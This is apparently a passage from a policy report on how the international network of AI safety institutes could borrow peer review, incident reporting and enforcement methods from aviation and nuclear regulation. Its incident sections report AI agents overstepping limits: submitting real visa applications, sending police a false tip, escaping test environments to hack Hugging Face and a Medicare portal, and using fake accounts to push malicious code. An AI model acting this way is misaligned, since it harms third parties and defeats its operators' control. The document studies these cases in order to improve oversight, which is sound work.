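Reviewers should ask their bluntest questions about independence from ministers. Many institutes belong to ministries that also promote the AI industry, much as NISA belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. The British institute is part of the technology ministry, and the American one is part of the Department of Commerce. Japan's is hosted by an agency that answers to METI, which also housed NISA. The conflict of interest is milder than NISA's because these institutes do not license anything. It would become more serious if governments used their findings to decide which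 models could go on sale.

Moving every institute out of its ministry would take years, so a review could start by checking whether anything prevents the minister from influencing the test results. Reviewers would compare drafts with published reports and interview testers without their managers present. At the American institute, they would also ask about the informal reports officials were asked to give to a White House office. Briefing the White House is normal for a government body, but changing a finding at its request would count as a failure.

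Reviewers should judge model access differently, because an institute does not control it. Britain lost early access to some American models in September 2026 through no fault of its testers. Its partners would learn little about the quality of its institute's work from a lower mark for that. Reviewers should judge whether the institute described its access honestly, including how many days it had and whether the safeguards were on. They could record the access itself separately, without marking it.

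Reviewers checking reproducibility have to choose the results themselves. Suppose an institute has published 20 results, three of which nobody can reproduce. Reviewers who check one at random have a 15% chance of picking one of those three. If they check five, the chance of finding at least one is 60%. Rerunning five full tests could be expensive, so they might rerun one and recalculate the other four from the stored transcripts. If a developer has withdrawn the model, recalculation may be the only option, and reviewers cannot tell from it whether the original testers set up the model badly.

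Each review could take five people about a week. At least one reviewer would come from outside the Network, such as a measurement scientist or a nuclear regulator, because institutes that will soon review each other have a reason to be lenient. Reviewing all ten members every two years would mean five reviews a year, or 25 person-weeks of visits plus preparation, which is modest for ten governments. The burden would be heaviest for a small institute with a dozen staff, so its review could cover only the tests it publishes.

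The Network should publish the result for each item, the institute's reply and a date for fixing each problem, while keeping interviews, dangerous test questions and developers' secrets confidential. It should not publish a total score, because an institute that met five of the six items would get 83%, above ICAO's world average, even if the item it failed was independence from ministers. If reviewers found that someone had altered a published finding for political or commercial reasons, the Network should tell all members immediately, as ICAO does with a significant safety concern.

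No member has to agree to any of this, and the American institute may refuse to let foreigners read its correspondence. Britain, as the Network's coordinator, could begin by inviting a review of its own institute. France set a precedent when it received the IRRS programme's first full review in 2006. The head of the French regulator then led the mission to Japan.

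## Reporting accidents and warning other countries, including rivals

Accidents expose weaknesses between scheduled peer reviews. The country where an accident happens usually learns of it first, but other countries may be using the same type of aircraft, reactor or AI model. They can act before the fault hurts someone else only if the warning arrives quickly and explains the cause.

### How aviation investigates a crash

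Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention gives the investigation to the country where the crash happened, or to the country that registered the aircraft if it came down in international waters. The investigating country must promptly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. Each may send a representative, who can visit the site, examine the evidence and comment on the draft report. These representatives often bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. Countries whose citizens died can send an expert with narrower rights.

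Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors hold their own proceedings. The annex also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes, because a pilot who expects them to be used in court has a reason to stay silent.

Investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible, but they can make recommendations at any time. Recommendations are not binding, but a government that receives one must reply within 90 days. Most of the important ones go to the regulator in the aircraft maker's home state, which can order a repair. That regulator sends its order to the other countries that have the aircraft type on their registers, and their authorities can make it binding on their own airlines.

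The investigation of British Airways flight 38 is an example of the procedure working. On 17 January 2008, a Boeing 777 arriving from Beijing lost power in both engines and landed short of the runway at Heathrow. All 152 people on board survived. British investigators led the inquiry, and American investigators took part because Boeing is an American company. They concluded that ice had built up in the fuel system during the long, cold flight, then broken loose and blocked a part that warms the fuel in the British-made engines.

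In September 2008, the investigators asked American and European regulators for temporary measures. The US regulator soon ordered new procedures for crews flying 777s with these engines. That November, an engine on a Delta 777 flying from Shanghai to Atlanta lost power in a similar way, and recovered after the crew followed the flight manual. European regulators, who oversaw the engine's design, later ordered airlines to fit a redesigned part. The final report came out in February 2010, about 17 months after airlines received the new instructions.

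The procedure works less well when the investigating government is at fault. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Annex 13 still put Iran in charge of the inquiry. Iran denied responsibility for three days, and experts did not read the flight recorders until July, in Paris.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials ruled out a leak of their own and asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet government first announced the accident that evening, in a brief statement nearly three days after the explosion.

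Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A country must give notice at once if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. It can notify the countries at risk directly or through the IAEA, and must give the time, place and nature of the accident and keep them informed. Each party names a contact point that is available day and night.

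The country where the accident happens decides whether the release could matter abroad, which is the weak point in the duty to warn other countries. In autumn 2017, laboratories across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to a Russian reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that the duty never applied.

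The duty to warn covers emergencies. The IAEA and the NEA introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to communicate how serious an event is.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
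| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | |
| 1 | Anomaly | |

Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The scale covers close calls as well as releases. The fire at Vandellòs released no radioactivity, but it damaged so many safety systems that few protections against an accident remained. Countries rate their own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 only after a month.

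Regulators share reports on what failed and why through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA and the NEA run together. Only participating countries can read the reports. The case for such a system predates Chernobyl. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators were misled and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but a clear warning never reached the operators of Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake 18 months later and lost the reactor. Chernobyl also had a precursor in 1983, when Soviet engineers at the Ignalina plant saw that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but the design stayed the same.

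### Did rivals really share?

Nuclear plant operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Paris in 1987 to plan an association of their own. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, when the United States and the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them. WANO had regional centres in Moscow, Atlanta, Paris and Tokyo. Its members exchanged reports on faults and began visiting one another's plants.

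So rivals can share accident information while they compete in weapons, but several things made it easier in this case. A disaster had already happened. The information concerned power plants, and an American utility could explain a pump failure to a Soviet one without losing customers or revealing anything about warheads. Relations were also improving, and Mikhail Gorbachev had political reasons to appear open. Even then, the Soviet account of Chernobyl in August 1986 blamed the operators and played down the reactor's design faults. The IAEA's experts corrected this account in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

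An older agreement fits AI better. In 1971, without a disaster to prompt them, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They agreed to this on a military subject, while relations were tense, because each side wanted to prevent the other from mistaking an accident for an attack. The agreement required very little technical disclosure, since a government could explain that an event was an accident without revealing how the weapon worked.

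### What counts as an AI incident

An aircraft accident is usually obvious, while an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions may leave only a few lines in a log. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

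Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count as an incident any event that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes having each developer write down why its model is safe to deploy, and treating anything that weakens one of those claims as an incident. A newly discovered way around a safeguard would then count even if no one had used it.

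The laws in force use narrower definitions. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the American state laws with the EU's and concludes that no AI agent's escape so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
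| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| White House demand of October 2026 | All AI companies | Immediately |

### The American demand and the European duty

The White House demand followed a series of mistakes by Anthropic's models in testing. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department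 on 8 October.

The next day, the White House's AI task force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the task force as saying this is "not optional", but notes that it named no penalties or means of enforcement. No federal law clearly requires such reports either, according to Fischer and Presta. The demand therefore depends on political pressure, which can be strong but may fade when officials or priorities change.

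The pressure had already eased by mid-November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report incidents, for a period of 12 months. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, describes the same meeting as a discussion of how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Reuters is the better source, so it is uncertain whether AI companies were offered any relief.

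The EU's reporting duty has a firmer legal basis, but its scope is unclear. The AI Act's list of reportable harms includes death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The code of practice adds reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The first test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews, the Office found this disclosure insufficient, along with one by Anthropic, whose model had got into three outside organisations. It sent both companies requests for information. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates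 AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but thinks future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that even this one clearly qualified, since nobody was hurt and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count is not binding. Regulators will have less time to warn others if they must first argue about whether a hack counts as an incident.

### The British institute's testing incident

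In July 2026 UK AISI, a member of the Network, had an accident to report. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated computer networks. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do at their best.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused the code. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

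The activity began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. It found that faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude they could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

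Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users involved. It also contacted other affected parties, kept working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned an outside review by METR. The incident was public by 6 August, at most nine days after its discovery, when Dunton (2026) reported it in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. UK AISI followed up on 1 October with changes to its security and on 23 October with an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

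This compares well with the 30 days allowed in aviation for a preliminary report. The institute also published its own mistakes, which Japan's nuclear regulator did not do before Fukushima. But its report mentions no warning to other governments or to the Network. The institute may have warned them privately. If it did not, a partner running similar tests with open internet access would have learned only from the blog post that its own agents might be attacking third parties.

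The incident also falls into a gap in the law, because the American state laws and the EU's AI Act require developers to report, and the operator here was a government institute. The incident would count as a control incident under the American guidance, but that guidance is voluntary and comes from another country.

### Channels between governments

A case in Australia shows what happens without an agreed channel. One of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so through a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. Australia belongs to the Network, so naming a contact point for such notices would have been easy.

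The Network does not appear to have created a working channel for reporting accidents. The Seoul statement of 2024 mentioned monitoring accidents only as a possible step, and the Paris Declaration's pledges on reporting have yet to produce such a channel. Members are developing their own procedures. Japan AISI, for example, assumes in its incident response framework that incidents are inevitable, and warns that an operator who cannot see how far a fault extends may shut down far more than necessary.

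Developers have something closer to WANO, an agreement among American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It is unclear how the companies use it. The founders of the industry forum behind the agreement were all American companies, whereas WANO had Soviet members from the start.

China is the hardest case. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle was useful, but it didn't require either country to warn the other about anything.

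The 1971 agreement suggests that a first duty could be to warn another country quickly about an accident it might mistake for a deliberate act. If the agent that broke into the Australian portal had instead entered a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese security officials would have seen an intrusion from American servers and could reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency. Quickly telling them that a company had lost control of a test, with the times and addresses involved, would have protected the United States as much as China without revealing any model weights or training methods.

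China might not believe such a message, because a government caught spying could claim that an AI agent had acted alone. The sender could make it more credible by sending it before China noticed the intrusion and by handing over the logs. Some officials would still prefer to say nothing, since a notice reveals where the agent got in and which of its traces the operator can see. But saying nothing is also risky when the other side may find the intrusion first.

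Information about ordinary weaknesses would be harder to share. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so they may well learn of faults that its developer would want to fix. Telling the developer would protect users everywhere but might also help a competitor improve. Civil reactors raised little of this conflict, so WANO's history is weak evidence that AI rivals will share this kind of information.

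### Choices in designing an AI reporting channel

A high reporting threshold keeps the number of reports manageable and reduces disputes over trivial errors, but a low one helps institutes spot patterns early. If a certain fault causes one near-miss in 50, and each of the ten institutes sees five near-misses a year, a single institute has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault in a year, while all ten together have a 64% chance. Anthropic's experience supports pooling reports, because any other customer of the outside partner involved would have wanted to know about its incidents. Anthropic reports that four earlier incidents with its models all came from hacking tests built by that partner, and that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

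A reporting channel could have two thresholds. An AI agent that reaches a person or system in another country would trigger an urgent notice, whether or not it did harm. Institutes would add near-misses to a shared record each month. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes formal notices to a designated authority from continuous exchange for learning.

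A short reporting deadline gives others time to protect themselves, but early reports contain errors, as Japan's ratings of the Fukushima accident did. A longer one lets a company establish the cause first, which was OpenAI's reason for making Australia wait. Aviation rules call for a brief notice at once and an explanation later, which avoids this choice. An AI notice due within 24 hours could be limited to which model acted, what it reached and whether it has stopped.

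Even a 24-hour reporting deadline does not speed up detection if it runs from discovery. The false tip reached Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned where it came from in early October. A deadline would have shortened only the second, shorter delay. Reports should therefore give the date of the event as well as the date of discovery, to show which companies and institutes fail to monitor their agents.

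Keeping accident reports confidential encourages candour, as in WANO's reviews, and stops attackers from learning how a safeguard was bypassed and using the same method. But publication lets victims who haven't yet been identified check their systems, and secrecy can also serve just to protect a company's reputation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked. Affected parties should always get the facts immediately. The public could get a summary within weeks, while the institutes keep technical details among themselves until the developer has fixed the fault.

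**Protection from liability.** Hoefer points out that engineers can learn from a candid report what failed, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also learn what the company knew and when. Protection encourages companies to report early, especially close calls that nobody else would discover. But if reporting excused a company from paying for the damage, it would have less reason to prevent the next incident. Annex 13 protects certain records and leaves victims free to sue. An AI rule could likewise bar courts from using the report as evidence of fault but let them consider the logs and the harm. Protection should lapse if the company reported late or left out something important.

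In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) favour combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports because each catches events the others miss. The Network cannot require developers to report, but its members can start by reporting incidents in their own tests. They would need only ten contact points, a one-page form and a promise to send it within a day.

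## Making members comply, and when a network becomes an authority

A member of the Network might break a promise to report accidents within a day if an accident is embarrassing. The other nine members could complain but could not punish it. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether informal networks of officials can get their members to comply without the power to punish them. In aviation and nuclear power, the most reliable pressure has come from governments, customers and insurers that act on a safety body's findings.

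### Two theories of regulatory networks

The best-known case for such networks is by the American international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, relies on three premises:

- Officials who do the same job in different countries share professional values. If they meet often in small groups, they care what their counterparts think of them.
- A network spreads information about its members, so a regulator that does poor work gets a bad reputation.
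- Members can only persuade one another, but each goes home to an office with legal powers and can carry out what the group has agreed.

Slaughter argues that governments can solve shared problems through networks, without a world government. One of her examples is the Basel Committee, in which central bankers and bank supervisors agree on common rules. Each member sent at most two people, the group met four times a year, and it relied on peer pressure to get members to carry out its agreements. Slaughter doubts that a network would expel a member, because governments dislike censuring each other and fear retaliation. She suggests milder penalties, such as withholding information or a committee seat, and strict conditions for joining. She concedes that she is generalising from clusters of examples.

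The law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier starts from different premises, which he summarised in Opinio Juris' *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009):

- Regulators answer to their own legislatures, courts and industries, so they put domestic interests first.
- A common standard helps some countries more than others. Specialised regulators cannot compensate the losers with a concession in another field, as diplomats can.
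- After the members agree, domestic firms press their regulator to apply the standard loosely, and the network can neither detect this reliably nor punish it.

Verdier concludes that networks succeed where interests converge. Where interests diverge, networks adopt weak standards or those that powerful states prefer, and compliance erodes. The Basel Committee's rules on how much capital banks must hold raised capital levels in the early 1990s. Banks then gradually persuaded national regulators to apply the rules less strictly, and the committee could do little about it. Securities regulators in the main financial centres cooperated well against fraud, but offshore centres that attracted business with lax rules cooperated only under pressure from powerful countries.

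*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009) defends networks by replying that treaties and courts fail too, and that coordination is valuable in itself. Both points are fair, but the response also concedes that the financial networks barely responded to the 2008 crisis. The dispute is hard to settle by counting successes because, as Zaring points out in *What Makes Networks Effective* (2009), scholars disagree about what success is.

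An example shows where the two theories differ. Suppose two institutes must choose a file format for test logs. Each wants to use whatever the other uses, so once they agree, neither gains by switching. Now suppose each must decide whether to publish damaging findings about its own country's developers. A lenient institute helps its developers win customers from the other country. Each cell in this invented table gives the benefit to country A first, then the benefit to country B.

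| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is lenient | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B both do better if both are strict, but each gains one point by cheating while the other stays strict. Slaughter answers that the two will meet again. Suppose B stops being strict for good once it catches A cheating. A then loses one point in every later round. If A values each round at 80% of the one before, those losses add up to four points (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ...). A therefore gains from cheating once only if its chance of being caught is below one in four.

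Verdier would reply that the payoffs change. If cheating brings six points instead of four, the immediate gain is three, and B has to catch A at least three times in four to deter it. Few networks detect cheating that well. On this reasoning, peer review and open test logs help even without penalties, because they raise the chance of getting caught. But they may not be enough once a lenient result is worth billions to a developer.

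The Network's agreed work so far, such as advice on splitting test questions and keeping logs, is mostly like agreeing on a file format, and both theories predict that it will go well. But Slaughter's third premise does not hold for most members. A Basel supervisor could order a bank in its own country to raise more capital, while among the Network's members only the EU AI Office has comparable powers over a developer. So even the optimistic theory gives less reason to expect success from the Network than from the bank supervisors.

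### How the United States and the EU punish weak aviation oversight

ICAO can embarrass a government with a bad audit, but it has no power to close a route. The United States and the EU close routes themselves, using ICAO's standards.

Since 1992 the FAA has rated foreign aviation authorities whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. Category 1 means an authority meets ICAO's minimum standards, and Category 2 means it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

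In May 2021 the FAA lowered Mexico to Category 2, after a reassessment begun the previous October found several failures to meet ICAO's standards. The FAA had assessed the Mexican authority, not the airlines, but the resulting restrictions applied to the airlines. Aeroméxico, Volaris and Viva Aerobus could not open routes to the United States, their largest foreign market, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Delta, Aeroméxico's partner and part-owner, had to take its flight numbers off Aeroméxico's flights. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico.

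Mexico took almost 28 months to regain its Category 1 rating. FAA experts helped the Mexican authority under an assistance agreement, and in 2023 Mexico's congress changed the aviation law to strengthen the authority. The FAA restored the rating that September.

The case shows how outside pressure can get a government to act. Mexico's airlines had a commercial reason to press their own government for reform, and the FAA offered help along with the penalty. However, the FAA had already downgraded Mexico in 2010 and restored its rating after only four months, so the first reforms either did not last or did not go far enough. The penalty also benefited the American airlines that competed with Mexico's, which gives any country in Mexico's position a reason to doubt the regulator's motives.

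The EU publishes a list of banned airlines. It adopted the scheme after an Egyptian charter aircraft crashed into the Red Sea in January 2004, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already barred the airline over safety problems, but the passengers had no public list to check. Under a 2005 law, the European Commission, advised by experts from the member states, can ban a single airline or every airline that a country supervises. Travel companies must also tell passengers which airline will fly them.

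In 2007 the EU banned all Indonesian airlines after a series of accidents. None of them was flying to Europe, so they lost no existing routes, but the ban gave European travellers and tour operators a reason to avoid them within Indonesia. The EU cleared the national airline, Garuda, and a few others in 2009, cleared more in later years and lifted the last of the bans in 2018. It could reward the better airlines early because it listed airlines individually, whereas the FAA gives a whole country a single rating.

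Both schemes can penalise a country without its consent. They depend on having a market that foreign airlines want to enter, and are much easier to use against Mexico or Indonesia than against the United States.

### Why American nuclear operators obey their own association

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American counterpart of WANO, in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island and ten years before WANO. Its teams visit plants and rate them from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but announces them to the heads of all the companies at a closed meeting, so an executive whose plant is rated badly has to sit with peers who know it.

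A poor rating also costs money. US law requires the owner of a reactor site to carry about $1 billion of property insurance, and most buy it from a company that the utilities own together. That insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. If an accident harms the public and the claims exhaust the damaged plant's own liability insurance, every other US reactor owner may have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how its fellow members run their plants.

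The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure by itself. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Early the next year, with the plant still closed, INPO sent the company's directors a scathing assessment. The chairman and the president both left soon afterwards. INPO's judgement had changed little, but after the shutdown the company's leaders could no longer ignore it.

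INPO helped to remove two executives, which the regulator had not done. This suggests that the two bodies achieved more together than either would have alone, but it is weak support for self-regulation by an association of AI developers with no regulator behind it. AI developers also compete for the same customers, whereas American utilities mostly sold power in separate regions, and no law makes Google pay for an accident at OpenAI.

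### From the Joint Aviation Authorities to EASA

Europe's aviation authorities once had a network much like the AI institutes'. Under arrangements signed in 1990, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) wrote common rules for aircraft, airlines and pilots. The JAA had no legal personality or powers of its own. A joint team examined a new aircraft type and recommended approval, and then each national authority issued its own certificate, sometimes with extra conditions. EU law made some of the rules binding, but countries adopted the rest at different times and interpreted them differently. Manufacturers complained that they still had no common approval.

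A 2002 EU law created EASA, which began work in September 2003. EASA issues one design certificate for the whole EU. National authorities still supervise most airlines and pilots, but EASA inspects those authorities, and the Commission can take a government to court for breaking the rules. The JAA closed in 2009.

This history supports Verdier's view that common rules without legal force have limits. But it also counts in favour of networks, because the JAA had spent years drafting rules and training people to work together, and EASA took over much of that work. An agency with legal powers would have taken longer to set up from nothing.

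The AI institutes could not easily make the same move. An existing legislature gave EASA its powers and an existing court could enforce them, but the Network's ten members share neither. The move also reduced the role of some JAA members. Norway and Switzerland take part in EASA without a vote, and Turkey, a full member of the JAA, is not a member of EASA. If the Network became an authority, some of its members would probably leave or lose influence too, and the United States, where most frontier models are built, might be the first to leave.

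### Who could apply such pressure in AI

Market access is the most obvious form of pressure. The EU can already fine a developer for breaking the AI Act, and most developers want European customers. It could go further by freezing new releases, as the FAA froze new Mexican routes in 2021, while leaving existing models on sale. The main obstacle is that Europe also needs the models. American travellers could still fly to Mexico on American airlines, but a European hospital or bank might find no equal substitute for a frontier model.

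The home state is in a stronger position because the developer is under its jurisdiction. Fortune (2026) reports that American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because of its capabilities, weeks after they had suspended two Anthropic models. It describes the government as acting with few rules and little transparency. The United States can therefore make developers comply, but other countries have no say in what it requires, and no foreign authority can downgrade the United States for poor oversight.

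Public buyers could act sooner than lawmakers. A health ministry could refuse to buy any model unless an institute had tested that version and published the results, and ten governments with the same requirement would together be a large customer. A developer could still decline and sell only to private firms. Smaller developers might also struggle to get their models tested, since most institutes have few staff, so buyers would need to accept tests from other qualified evaluators.

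Insurers currently have the least leverage over developers. No law requires a frontier developer to insure against the harm its models could do, and insurers have few past losses on which to base a price. One faulty model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once, a kind of risk insurers avoid. Some have started to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies instead of asking for safety tests. Compulsory insurance would change this, especially if developers had to cover one another's largest losses, as reactor owners do. Insurers would then want test results, and would probably pay for better ones.

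### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, an August 2023 paper by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes using market pressure to enforce an international AI standard. A new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, not models or companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and whether its regulator enforced them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling those jurisdictions the specialised chips that AI needs. The proposal excludes military AI. It borrows from ICAO, the UN's shipping agency and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a network that assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

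The FATF is the most encouraging of these precedents because it has no treaty. Its members examine one another, and it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat business with a listed country as riskier, which gives the country's own banks a reason to demand reform. But Verdier's summary mentions this kind of body as a channel for coercion by powerful states.

Certifying countries has two advantages for AI. The auditors would need to see a regulator's files but not a developer's model, so a government would have less reason to refuse an audit on security grounds. Each country could also keep its own laws and agencies, as long as they met the standard.

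A more immediate problem is that most countries have little to certify. Britain's institute has excellent testers but no power to stop a release. That gap may remain for some time, since the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The United States has state laws and a voluntary federal testing scheme. Supporters can fairly answer that the prospect of certification would give legislatures a reason to act, much as the downgrade did in Mexico. Slaughter makes a similar point about the conditions that countries accept to join the EU.

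The trade ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and anyone can copy an open model and rename it. The scheme would be more workable if it began with a few large sellers of models, computing services and chips. That would leave gaps, but so does the FAA's scheme, which does not rate countries whose airlines never fly to the United States.

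The strongest objection is that if the United States declined to join, a threat by France or Japan to ban American models would be barely credible today, because the ban would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States. Trager and colleagues rely on wide participation to solve this, and a large enough group of markets could matter to developers even if one government refused. A ban on new public contracts would also be a more believable first penalty than a ban on all imports. But these measures only reduce the problem, and a scheme that certified every country except the home countries of the leading developers would miss most of the risk.

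Certification can also create false confidence. Foreign reviewers found Japan's nuclear regulator independent in 2007, and the FAA appeared competent when it approved the 737 MAX. A dangerous model could also come from a certified jurisdiction, so countries would still need tests of the models themselves.

### Three initiatives of autumn 2026

Governments have started to discuss a stronger arrangement. On 21 September, heads of government and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). (A Dutch version a day later listed 21 countries.) These leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified outside evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members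 to explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The Call does not mention the Network, although four of the countries that signed it (Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore) and the EU are Network members. The signatories request action from others without binding themselves. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Three weeks later, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

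The Paris Declaration of 9 November is more detailed, and its signatories include companies. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only where "appropriate and proportionate" and in line with existing practices, so a developer could argue that its current arrangements already meet this promise. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository of tests and results. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

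Of the three texts, only the one published by the Dutch government gives the Network a role, in making test results comparable. It sets no deadlines or penalties and assigns no one to check compliance. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the agreement lacks teeth. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, India, Google or Meta. The Dutch text lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc lists six countries and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

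Britain's plan is the least developed. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The British institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, but the announcement does not mention the Network that Britain coordinates.

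| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published in September 2026 | Signed in November 2026 | Proposed for 2027 |
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nine governments and nine companies | None yet |
| Main duties | None on signatories; asks for mandatory testing and a possible new institution | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, published findings | Human control, disclosure, outside checks, beneficial use |
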